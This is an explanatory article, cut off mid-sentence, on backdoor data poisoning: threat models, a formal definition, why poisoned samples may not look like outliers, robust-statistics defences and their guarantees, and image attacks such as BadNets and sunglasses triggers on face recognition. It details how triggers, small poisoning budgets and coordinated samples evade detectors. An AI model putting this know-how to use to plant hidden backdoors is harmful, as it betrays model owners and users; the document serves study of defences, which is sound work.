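# Backdoor data poisoning in deep learning: what poisoned training samples are and how they differ from other outliers

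## What a backdoor poisoning attack is, and what an outlier is

In a backdoor poisoning attack, someone who controls a small part of a machine learning model's training data uses it to teach the model to give a chosen output whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. The pattern is the trigger, the chosen output is the target output, and the learned link between them is the backdoor. On inputs without the trigger, the model behaves about as it would have without the attack, so its owner can test it at length and see nothing wrong.

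In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace attacks on training data back to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. They credit Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor poisoning attack, on image classifiers in 2017. Many defences since then have treated the attacker's samples as outliers that a defender could find and remove. How well this works is hard to judge, partly because writers on the subject use "outlier" for at least four different properties.

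### The parts of a classifier

A spam filter is an example of a classifier, a program that takes an input and picks one label from a fixed list. Its training set is a collection of past emails, say 10,000 of them, half of them spam. Somebody, often the recipient, has labeled each email "spam" or "legitimate". In deep learning, the classifier is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

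Loss measures how much the filter disagrees with the label on a single email. The filter gives each possible label a probability, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the label in the training set. If the filter gives an advertisement a 0.99 probability of being spam, and the label is "spam", the loss is 0.01. If the same advertisement were labelled "legitimate", the loss would be 4.6. Loss depends on the model as well as the email and its label, so a different model can give the same labelled email a very different loss.

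The network turns the words of the email into final probabilities layer by layer. Each inner layer computes a list of numbers, called a representation of the email. Training tends to give similar representations to emails that call for the same label, even when their wording has little in common.

### The threat model

A threat model sets out who can do what, and when. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker first inserts or alters some of the training samples. The victim, unaware of this, trains the model as usual. Later the attacker gives the trained model an input containing the trigger. Suppose the trigger is the sentence "The blue heron came early this year", and the attacker has added 100 advertisements containing it to a spam filter's training set, labeled "legitimate". If the filter learns to associate the sentence with that label, advertisements containing it will reach the inbox, whatever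 they are selling.

Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses the same distinction as the main division of its survey, separating attacks on training alone from attacks on both training and testing.

Attackers can often reach training data without much difficulty, because the people who build datasets collect material from outsiders. Goldblum and colleagues describe a passive route, in which the attacker puts corrupted material on the web and waits for harvesting programs to collect it, and an active route, in which the attacker sends samples directly to a system that gathers them, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to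 poison Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious emails would get past it. They could try this because Google kept updating the classifier on newly received mail. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) identifies poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) as two routes for attacking coding agents.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the network's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Researchers study the white-box case mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst adversary, not because they expect to meet one. The heron attack requires very little knowledge, only a reasonable guess that the network will learn to rely on a sentence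 that predicts a label. Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. Some can supply emails but can't influence how others label them, so they have to use correct-label attacks (the literature calls them clean-label), in which the poisoned samples carry labels that a human would accept.

The defender usually knows less than the attacker. In the threat model of *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), the defender does not know what the trigger looks like or whether anyone has poisoned the dataset.

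### Attacks that resemble it

Older poisoning attacks aimed to make a model work badly. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 how to do this to SpamBayes, a simple statistical spam filter. As Goldblum and colleagues recount it, the attacker gets emails full of legitimate vocabulary into the training set under the label "spam", and the filter begins to mark people's real correspondence as spam. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and observe that an owner can usually detect it because standard measures such as accuracy drop sharply. A backdoor attacker wants accuracy to stay high, because an owner who sees that a model is broken will replace it, and the backdoor will be lost. Testing the model on ordinary data, the most natural check an owner can make, therefore does not reveal a competent backdoor attack.

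Another attack, targeted poisoning, makes the model misclassify a few test inputs that the attacker chose in advance. It uses no trigger, and the attacker doesn't alter those inputs. A backdoor is more general, since the heron sentence works even on advertisements written after the attack.

An evasion attack happens after training. The attacker alters an input to an honestly trained model so that the model gets it wrong, often by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. An evasion attacker exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker plants one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that if a backdoor flips a correct classification after a small change to the input, the changed input is also an adversarial example. The two cases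 still differ in how the model acquired the weakness.

The same paper considers a different attacker, the party that trains the model. In its main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns one that does well on the bank's test data, but keeps a secret method for changing any application very slightly, for instance in the least significant bits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. In one construction, the company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can then tell this classifier from an honest one, even with access to the training data and all the weights. Microsoft researchers have since planted a backdoor in an AI agent by editing fewer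 than ten neurons of the finished model, without any retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026; Microsoft, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*, 2026).

Neither of these backdoors involves a poisoned sample, so inspecting the training set would not reveal them. Recent surveys distinguish between ways of planting a backdoor for this reason. *SoK* (2025) lists poisoned data, malicious code and altered weights, and *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) separates data poisoning from control of the training procedure and from changes to a pretrained model. The question of whether poisoned samples are outliers applies only to backdoors planted through the training data.

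### A formal definition

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a backdoor attack using a clean training set S and a budget α, the largest fraction of S that the attacker may manipulate. The paper puts a typical budget at around 1%. The attacker splits S into a part to poison, S_P, and a part to leave unchanged, S_C, with |S_P| ≤ α|S|. The attacker also chooses a trigger function τ, which systematically changes a sample's input and label. The attacker then applies τ to every sample in S_P and replaces S_P with the resulting poisoned set, P = τ(S_P). The victim trains on S_C ∪ P.

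To state what makes the attack a success, the definition needs a measure of how a model trained on one set performs on another:

Perf(S → S′) = (1/|S′|) · Σ f(z; S), summed over the samples z in S′

Here f(z; S) is a score for the sample z = (x, y) after training on S. Khaddaj and colleagues use the classification margin, roughly the lead that the label y has over its rivals in the model's scores. The probability that the model answers y would also do. Now let S′ be a set of clean inputs that the attacker cares about. The attack has to meet two requirements:

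- Effectiveness: Perf(S_C ∪ P → τ(S′)) is large.
- Imperceptibility: Perf(S_C ∪ P → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′).

Since τ changes labels as well as inputs, a high score on τ(S′) means the model gives the target label to inputs with the trigger. The term "imperceptibility" is a little misleading, because it means that performance on clean inputs stays about the same and has nothing to do with whether a person could see the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues use a bright red square on a photograph as their example of a trigger.

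In the spam example, S has 10,000 emails, α is 0.01, S_P consists of 100 advertisements, and τ adds the heron sentence and sets the label to "legitimate". An attacker who can't control labels can take S_P from the legitimate emails instead. Their labels then stay the same, so the definition also covers correct-label attacks. The trigger that τ adds can also vary from sample to sample. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) allows for triggers that a separate program generates to suit each image.

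That survey assumes the attacker adds samples instead of replacing existing ones, and defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the dataset. The denominator matters because the 100 heron emails make up 1% of the whole training set but about 2% of the emails labeled "legitimate". The difference can be much larger in a task with many classes.

In experiments, two percentages usually stand in for the two requirements. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that receive the target label. With t for the target label, T(x) for the input x with the trigger added, and ŷ for the model's answer, *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* writes them as

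clean accuracy = P[ŷ(x) = y]

attack success rate = P[ŷ(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t]

The condition y ≠ t restricts the count to inputs whose true label is not the target, and *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) applies the same restriction to text. Without this restriction, a filter with no backdoor can score high. Suppose such a filter lets through 20 of 1,000 advertisements and 980 of 1,000 legitimate emails. Adding the heron sentence to all 2,000 and counting every "legitimate" result gives a score of 50%, while counting only the advertisements gives 2%. A poisoned filter's score should be compared with that 2%, because some advertisements get through even without a trigger.

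Clean accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, so a model's behavior on very rare inputs hardly affects it. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank has this problem when it spot-checks its loan classifier.

Both requirements in the definition concern the trained model's behavior, so any samples that produce the required behavior can make up P. They don't have to look strange, lie far from the samples in S_C or fit their labels badly.

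To leave clean performance unchanged, the trigger must be rare among ordinary inputs with labels other than the attacker's target. If 5% of all genuine advertisements already contained the heron sentence, a filter with a working backdoor would let those through as well, and its accuracy on advertisements would fall by about five points. Vassilev and colleagues also make rarity in normal operation a condition of an effective attack. But a rare trigger doesn't by itself make an email unusual, because nearly every unpoisoned email contains some sentence that appears nowhere else in the training set.

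### Four meanings of "outlier"

Looking for outliers is a method from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with partly corrupted data. Its usual assumption, the contamination model, is that a share 1 − ε of the data comes from a well-behaved distribution D, while an adversary picks the remaining share ε. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the prevailing approach to backdoor defence as applying this model to deep learning. However, finding outliers requires a measure of how far a sample deviates from the rest, and the different measures in use identify different samples as outliers.

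The simplest way to define an outlier is by distance. Each email is represented as a list of word counts, and it is an outlier if its list is far from the rest. Adding the seven-word heron sentence raises seven counts by one, which moves the email by √7, or about 2.6. Two ordinary emails whose counts differ by one for 200 words are about 14 apart. By this measure, a poisoned advertisement stays among the other advertisements, while a harmless newsletter in Finnish is far from the other emails. Many text systems give rare words extra weight, which moves the poisoned email further out. Whether an email is an outlier therefore depends on the distance chosen, and raw distance between emails or images is often a poor guide to how a network will process them.

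Others use "outlier" to mean a sample with high loss under a good model. A filter trained on clean mail would give a heron advertisement labelled "legitimate" a loss of perhaps 4.6, well above the average, but it would do the same for an honest advertisement filed in the wrong folder. A correct-label poisoned sample may have no such conflict between content and label. The owner also seldom has a filter trained on clean mail. The available filter was trained on the poisoned emails, and if it has learned the backdoor, it labels them "legitimate" with high confidence, so their loss is close to zero. An email that is an outlier under a clean model can therefore be among the best-fitted samples under the owner's model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists several training methods that limit the influence of high-loss samples. These can help against a backdoor only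 if the poisoned samples still have a high loss at the point in training where the method acts.

A sample may also have an unusual representation, meaning the numbers that an inner layer of a network produces for it. The defender computes these numbers for every training sample and looks for samples that stand apart, even if they looked ordinary as emails or images. The network has often trained on the suspect data, so the result depends partly on what it learned from the poisoned samples. Vassilev and colleagues report that this kind of outlier detection has been effective for one common type of image network, but that Severi and colleagues found two such methods ineffective against correct-label backdoors in malware classifiers. The successes of such detection led Goldwasser and colleagues to suspect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data could not meet their strict standard of undetectability.

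Finally, "outlier" can mean any sample that did not come from the clean distribution D, which is the sense that fits the contamination model. Every poisoned sample is an outlier in this sense because it comes from the attacker. The definition depends only on a sample's origin. If an attacker and an honest user submit identical emails to the same training set, only the attacker's email is an outlier, even though no measurement could tell the two apart. The Finnish newsletter is not an outlier in this sense as long as some users really do receive newsletters in Finnish.

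Poisoned samples are outliers by definition only in the sense of origin, and that alone doesn't make them detectable. Whether they also stand out by distance, loss or representation is an empirical question, and the answer can change from one attack to the next. Vassilev and colleagues explain that methods for cleaning a training set rely on poisoned samples being "typically different than regular training samples". An attacker can try to break this assumption. They add that such cleaning works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Wang and Luan judge most training-time defences largely ineffective when the poisoned samples appear statistically benign. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data.

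Defining outliers by their origin is still useful. The contamination model allows the adversary to choose the ε share freely, so it covers backdoor attackers, and any guarantee that holds against every adversary it allows also holds against them. But such a guarantee does not use the fact that backdoor samples share a trigger and a target output, and it may not concern the attacker's goal. The usual adversary in robust statistics wants to spoil an estimate of something about D, whereas a backdoor attacker can succeed even if the victim learns an excellent model of D, provided that the trigger works on inputs that almost never occur under D.

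## Arbitrary outliers in robust statistics: what can be guaranteed

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the mean of a distribution from 1,000 measurements, and somebody has freely chosen 50 of them to spoil the estimate. Statisticians have studied such problems since the 1960s, and for many they can prove how much damage the worst possible choice would do. A backdoor attacker also controls a small share of the data, so one might expect these proofs to limit the damage from a backdoor too.

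### Estimating a single number

If we add 50 outliers, all equal to 100, to 950 values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean of the 1,000 values is about 50 × 100 / 1,000 = 5. This is higher than any of the clean values is likely to be. Outliers of one million would move the mean to about 50,000, so there is no limit to how far the outliers can move it.

The median moves by only about 0.07. About 500 values lie below it, and these are all clean because the outliers are all at the top. They make up 52.6% of the clean values, and a standard normal variable falls below 0.066 with that probability. The median would move no further if the outliers were at a million. With 10 outliers and 990 clean values, it moves by only about 0.01, which is less than the typical sampling error of about 0.04 for the median of 1,000 clean values.

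The example follows the oldest contamination model, due to the statistician Peter Huber. In Huber's model, the samples come from a mixture

P = (1 − ε)X + εN

where X is the clean distribution and N is any distribution the adversary likes. The adversary chooses N without seeing the clean samples and can't remove any of them. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, mostly work with a stronger adversary, who looks at n clean samples first and then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The backdoor attacker in Khaddaj and colleagues' definition is a special case. Given 1,000 clean values, the stronger adversary could delete the 50 lowest and put 50 new ones at 100. The new median is the value that used to be 550th from the bottom, about 0.13, so the damage roughly doubles.

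No method can do much better than the median here. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that an adversary can add one set of outliers to data from one normal distribution, and a different set to data from another, so that the two mixtures are identical. With 5% outliers, this works for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means about 0.13 apart. Nobody could tell the two cases apart, even with unlimited data, so any estimate of the mean must be off by at least 0.066 in one of them. A smaller ε reduces this error.

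All of this relies on knowing that the clean data are normally distributed. Suppose that 1% of an insurer's customers claim $50,000 in a year and the rest claim nothing, so the mean is $500. An adversary who can replace 1% of the records can turn every claim into a zero, and no method could then recover the true mean. An adversary could also add a few huge claims to a dataset that has none, and the result would look exactly like an honest dataset with a few huge claims.

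Some assumption about the clean data is therefore unavoidable. A common one is bounded covariance, meaning that the clean data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. Any fraction ε of the clean values then lies, on average, at most σ/√ε from the mean, because otherwise those values alone would push the variance above σ². Together they can shift the mean by at most ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. For the insurer, σ is about $5,000 and ε is 0.01, so σ√ε is about $500, the same amount the adversary took away.

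Diakonikolas and Kane show that the best achievable error under bounded covariance is of order σ√ε. If the clean data are normal, the best achievable error is of order ε, which is much smaller. In both cases, the error shrinks with the adversary's share of the data. Under bounded covariance, cutting that share from 1% to 0.01% cuts the worst-case error from about 0.1σ to about 0.01σ.

### Many dimensions

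An email or an image is represented as a long list of numbers, and outliers are much easier to hide in many dimensions than in one. Suppose each clean point has 10,000 coordinates, all independent and standard normal. Its distance from the mean is then almost always close to √10,000 = 100, which would be absurdly far in one dimension. Now let 5% of the data be outliers at the point whose coordinates all equal 1. This point is also exactly 100 from the clean mean, so distance doesn't distinguish the outliers from clean points. Yet they shift the mean by 0.05 in every coordinate, a total distance of 5.

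Taking the median of each coordinate separately does slightly worse. Each median is off by 0.066, and the errors add up to 6.6. In general, methods like this can have errors that grow with ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions. John Tukey proposed a median that takes every direction into account at once, which keeps the error at order ε for normal data. But computing it is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known.

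Two groups found fast methods with much better guarantees in 2016. One method, filtering, relies on the fact that outliers can move the mean far only if they pull in roughly the same direction. If they point in random directions, their effects mostly cancel out. To move the mean by δ in some direction, a fraction ε of outliers must lie on average δ/ε out in that direction. This adds at least

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

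to the variance there. In the example, δ is 5 and ε is 0.05, so the outliers add about 500 to a variance that should be 1. Even a shift of 0.3 would add 1.8. A defender can look for this excess without knowing which points are outliers:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data should have, stop and use the mean of the remaining points.
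3. Otherwise, remove points that lie far out in that direction and start again.

The third step also removes some clean points. In one version, the algorithm removes points at random, with a higher probability for those further out. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that on average this removes at least as many outliers as clean points. Given enough samples, the final error under bounded covariance is of order σ√ε in any number of dimensions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) showed that filtering achieves this error with close to the smallest possible number of samples.

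Filtering only has to find the outliers that substantially affect the mean, which Diakonikolas and Kane call "consequential outliers". They point out that finding every outlier may be impossible, because outliers at an ordinary distance in random directions can look just like clean points. It's also unnecessary, since such outliers barely affect the mean. But which outliers are consequential depends on what one is estimating. A hundred poisoned emails might hardly change the average email and still completely change how a spam filter treats the heron sentence.

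### From means to classifiers

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much damage an attacker could do to a classifier whose owner removes outliers before training. In their setup, the attacker adds εn poisoned samples to n clean ones. The owner discards samples that lie too far from the center of their class, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. They derive an approximate limit on the average loss on clean test data:

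worst-case clean loss ≲ min over θ of [ average clean training loss of θ + ε × largest loss of θ on any sample that passes the outlier check ]

Loss is never negative, so a classifier's loss on the clean data can't exceed its total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Training minimizes that total, so the trained classifier's total loss is no higher than that of a classifier with any fixed parameters θ. Every θ therefore gives a valid upper limit on the trained classifier's loss on the clean data, and an algorithm searches for the θ that gives the lowest limit. The limit is approximate because it assumes that training and test losses are close and that discarding a few clean outliers makes little difference to the classifier.

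The limit depends heavily on the data. When Steinhardt and colleagues gave the owner the true class centers, they could certify an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens, and at most 10% for telling dogs from fish, even with 30% poisoned data. The strongest attack they found caused an error of only 4%. On film reviews from IMDB, however, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the many irrelevant words let poisoned samples vary more and still pass the outlier check. In practice, the owner also has to estimate the class centers from the poisoned data. The attacker can then move the centers, and 30% poisoned data raised the error on the digits to 40%.

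In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, designed attacks to evade outlier detectors and tested them against five. Two detectors measured a sample's distance from its class center, one in every direction and the other only along the line between the two class centers. The other three measured its loss, its distance from its nearest neighbors, and how far it lay outside the main directions in which the data varied. Adding 3% poisoned data still raised the error on clean test data from 3% to 24% for the Enron spam dataset, and from 12% to 29% for IMDB. The study doesn't prove a limit on what other attacks could do.

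The attacks succeeded because the poisoned samples were coordinated. Unusual points placed close together all have near neighbours, so a detector that flags isolated points misses them. If the classifier fits the poisoned samples, they also have low loss. Such samples are outliers because of their origin, but their distance and loss may look normal. Older attacks, whose designers had not considered defences, all failed against the detectors. Koh and colleagues conclude that these detectors are better suited to independent anomalies, such as random measurement errors, than to coordinated attacks.

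*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies filtering, which is designed for coordinated outliers, to training. Each sample has a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how its loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training adjusts the parameters according to the average gradient, which outliers can distort like any other mean. Sever first trains a model as usual and computes every sample's gradient at the end. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the samples whose gradients lie furthest out along it, and trains again.

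The guarantee has the same form as the one for means. If the gradients of the clean samples have bounded covariance, Sever ends at parameters where the average gradient on the clean distribution is close to zero, with an error of order σ√ε. For simple models such as linear classifiers, whose loss has no local minima worse than the global one, the average clean loss is therefore close to its minimum. The guarantee is weaker for a neural network, because the gradient can be zero at parameters where the loss is much higher than its minimum.

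Sever also did well in experiments. Diakonikolas and colleagues attacked the Enron spam filter with Koh and colleagues' method, using 1% outliers. Sever's error never exceeded 7.4%, while the worst errors of the other defences ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. Without outliers, the error was 3%.

With 3% outliers, some attacks raised Sever's error to as much as 13.5%. The classifier gave some of the outliers the labels the attacker wanted, so their gradients were zero and Sever couldn't detect them. After Sever removed other outliers, the classifier stopped giving these outliers those labels, and Sever could then detect them. A third round of removal brought the error back down to at most 7.4% on these attacks.

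This weakness could be more serious with a backdoor. A network that has learned the backdoor assigns the attacker's label to the poisoned samples with high confidence, so their gradients may be close to zero as well. Removing a few of these samples may not expose the others, because those that remain may be enough to maintain the backdoor.

A more basic problem is that these results all concern averages over clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average loss, Sever's guarantee is about the same quantity, and Koh and colleagues measure the error rate. Rare inputs, such as those with a backdoor trigger, hardly affect these averages, so a proof that the error is below 7% wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

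The limited experimental evidence on this point agrees. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried robust training methods from this line of research, in which they include Sever, and report that these could not reliably detect backdoor samples. They note that the methods were meant for attacks that lower test accuracy. They report the result in one sentence, without numbers, so it doesn't show how often each method failed or why. They had much more success looking for excess variance in the network's representations.

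### Guarantees for individual inputs

Robust training can still offer some protection against backdoors. A guarantee that holds for each individual input, not just on average, would also apply to inputs with a trigger. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a guarantee by limiting how much any single training sample can affect the result.

Levine and Feizi's method splits the training set into k parts and trains a separate classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based only on that sample's content. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and uses the remainder after dividing by k. An attacker who adds a sample therefore changes only one part. To classify a new input, the method takes a vote among all k classifiers and returns the most common label.

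Suppose there are 100 spam filters, and 70 of them call an email spam while 30 call it legitimate. Each added sample can affect only one filter, so at worst it turns one vote for "spam" into a vote for "legitimate" and narrows the gap by two. After 19 added samples, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and the result is still "spam". A twentieth could produce a tie, and the outcome would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. In general, the number of changes that cannot alter the result is

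⌊(votes for the winner − votes for its strongest rival − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the tie-breaking rule favors the rival and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the old version from one part and adding the new one to another. A limit of 19 changes therefore covers 19 added samples but only nine altered ones.

Now suppose the email is an advertisement with the heron sentence. If the filters vote 70 to 30 for "spam", any training set that differs from the owner's by at most 19 added or removed emails would give the same result, including the one the owner would have had without the attack. The owner can work this out from the votes, without knowing the trigger or which emails are poisoned, and without assuming anything about the distribution of clean emails.

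The guarantee shows only that the poisoned emails did not change the answer for this email. Filters trained on clean data might also have got it wrong, and if adding the heron sentence were enough to cause that, partition-and-vote training wouldn't help. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the answer must stay the same when the attacker changes both the training data and the test input. It meets this definition by combining partition-and-vote training with random noise on the test input, and demonstrates the method on two standard image datasets. This second guarantee covers only triggers that change the input by less than a set distance, so it may not extend to a conspicuous trigger.

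The method also tolerates only a small number of poisoned samples, never more than half the number of classifiers. The heron attack from earlier adds 100 emails to a training set of 10,000, which is too many for 100 filters. Tolerating this attack would take at least 200 filters that all agreed, each trained on about 50 emails. The limit is on the number of poisoned samples, not their fraction, which matters for language models with very large training sets.

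Classifiers trained on so little data make more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured this on handwritten digits (MNIST), small color photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many training images could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still certain to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated for half of test images |
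|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

The loss of accuracy is small for digits, which a classifier can learn from a few dozen examples. It is severe for CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network trained by Tran and colleagues on all 50,000 images reached 92.67%. Fifty classifiers reach only 70.16%, and they guarantee protection against nine added images for half of the test set. Using more classifiers doesn't solve the problem, because they become so inaccurate that the votes are close, which weakens the guarantee too.

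A variant does much better when the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels, and uses only the labels in its own part of the training data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such classifiers together reached 89.02% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels for half of the test images. But this doesn't protect against a typical backdoor attack, in which the attacker also adds a trigger to the images.

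The method also requires a lot of computation and storage. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), users may have to train and store thousands of models and run all of them for each prediction. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) finds that an ensemble of only a few classifiers can achieve stronger guarantees if each classifier is itself robust, but this result covers only changed labels and very wide networks. Another approach, which *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes as complementary to voting, calculates how far poisoned data could shift the parameters of a single model during training.

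*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean samples to classify a given input correctly, no method trained on N samples can tolerate many more than N/n poisoned ones. Partition-and-vote training comes within a constant factor of this limit when it uses the learner that needs the least data. If the conjecture is right, stronger protection of this kind will require larger training sets or learners that need fewer samples.

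## Image attacks with wrong labels and with correct labels

In robust statistics, the adversary may choose any samples, but backdoor attacks on image classifiers have used a few kinds, mostly ordinary images with a small change, a false label, or both. Whether a poisoned sample stands out depends largely on which of these the attacker used.

### A mark and a false label

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers an attacker who, like the company in the loan example, trains the network for somebody else. The user accepts the finished model if it does well on test images the attacker has never seen. Such an attacker could change anything, including the weights, but Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly by adding samples to the training set. Later researchers could therefore reuse the method for attackers with much less access.

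Gu and colleagues first attacked a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner was dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. They picked training images at random, added copies with the trigger to the training set, and gave each copy a false label.

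One version of the attack gave all marked copies of one digit the same false label, so that a marked 1 might become a 5. Across all 90 such pairs, tested with a single-pixel mark, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while at least 99.9% of marked test digits received the attacker's label. Another version gave each marked digit the label of the next one up, so a 3 became a 4. This is harder to learn, because the network must still recognize the marked digit to give the intended wrong answer. It gave that answer for more than 99% of marked digits, and its average error on clean ones was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network trained only on clean data.

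The second target was a system that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Gu and colleagues used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They added a trigger to photographs of stop signs and labelled those signs as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs classified as speed-limit signs |
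|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the image as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

BadNets describes the average accuracy of the backdoored networks as comparable to that of the honestly trained network, which was true for the yellow square and flower triggers. But accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, the target class, fell with all three triggers, and by 12 points with the bomb. An owner who tested each class separately might have noticed the drop.

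*BadNets* includes little about how many poisoned samples an attacker needs. Gu and colleagues note that the attack on digits worked even when marked images made up only 10% of the training set, but later work showed that far fewer are enough. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and needed only about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000, or 0.15%.

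The attack depends on the mark and the false label appearing together. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained simple classifiers on 8,000 handwritten digits, a fifth of which had false labels. When they chose the false labels at random and left the images alone, the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. When they instead put a white square on each mislabelled image and gave all of these images the same label, accuracy was 89.8%, and the classifier gave that label to 98.8% of test digits with the square. Random labels did less harm to a random forest, which combines many decision trees and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

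### Fewer samples, and a test of distance

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered a much weaker attacker, who might be an employee on the team that collects photographs for a face-recognition lock. This person can add a few images to the training data but can't see the rest of it, doesn't know what network the company uses and has no part in the training. Chen and colleagues tested such attacks on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Without poisoning, their network recognized 97.83% of test images correctly.

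In the simplest attack, the attacker takes one photograph of a face, makes five copies with faint random noise, and adds them to the training data under another person's name. Chen and colleagues tried this ten times with different photographs. Each time, the network identified the original photograph and all 20 new noisy copies as the other person, and its ordinary accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. The backdoor is very narrow because the whole photograph is the trigger.

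A trigger that anyone can wear is more useful to an attacker. Chen and colleagues digitally added purple sunglasses to assorted faces and labelled every image with the target person's name. After training with 57 such images, the network identified about 90% of faces wearing the sunglasses as the target. The 57 images made up about 0.01% of the whole training set, but they would be roughly a tenth of the images labelled with the target's name if the target had the dataset's average of about 470 other images.

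The trigger can be much fainter in the training images than in the images the attacker uses later. Chen and colleagues also blended the sunglasses into the training images at 20% strength, which made them hard to see, and used them at full strength on the test images. Again, 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate above 90%.

Not every trigger worked so well. With faint black-framed reading glasses, 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate of only 7.25%, perhaps because the frames cover less of the face. With 577 samples, the success rate exceeded 90% for all the glasses tested. Five volunteers also wore real sunglasses in front of a camera. Forty poisoned samples were enough to make the network misidentify two of them every time, but 200 weren't enough for the other three.

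Chen and colleagues then tried to find the poisoned samples by distance. They measured how far each training image lay from the average of all the training images and removed the furthest 5%, up to 30,000 images. This removed no poisoned samples for either the noisy copies or the faint glasses.

Distance misses such samples because it adds up differences over the whole image. Two honest photographs differ in lighting, background and pose, which changes nearly every pixel, often by a lot. Suppose the pixels of an ordinary face photograph typically differ from the average image by 40 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The noise in the five copies changes each value by at most 5 levels, and typically by about 2.9. Because the noise is random, the two combine as

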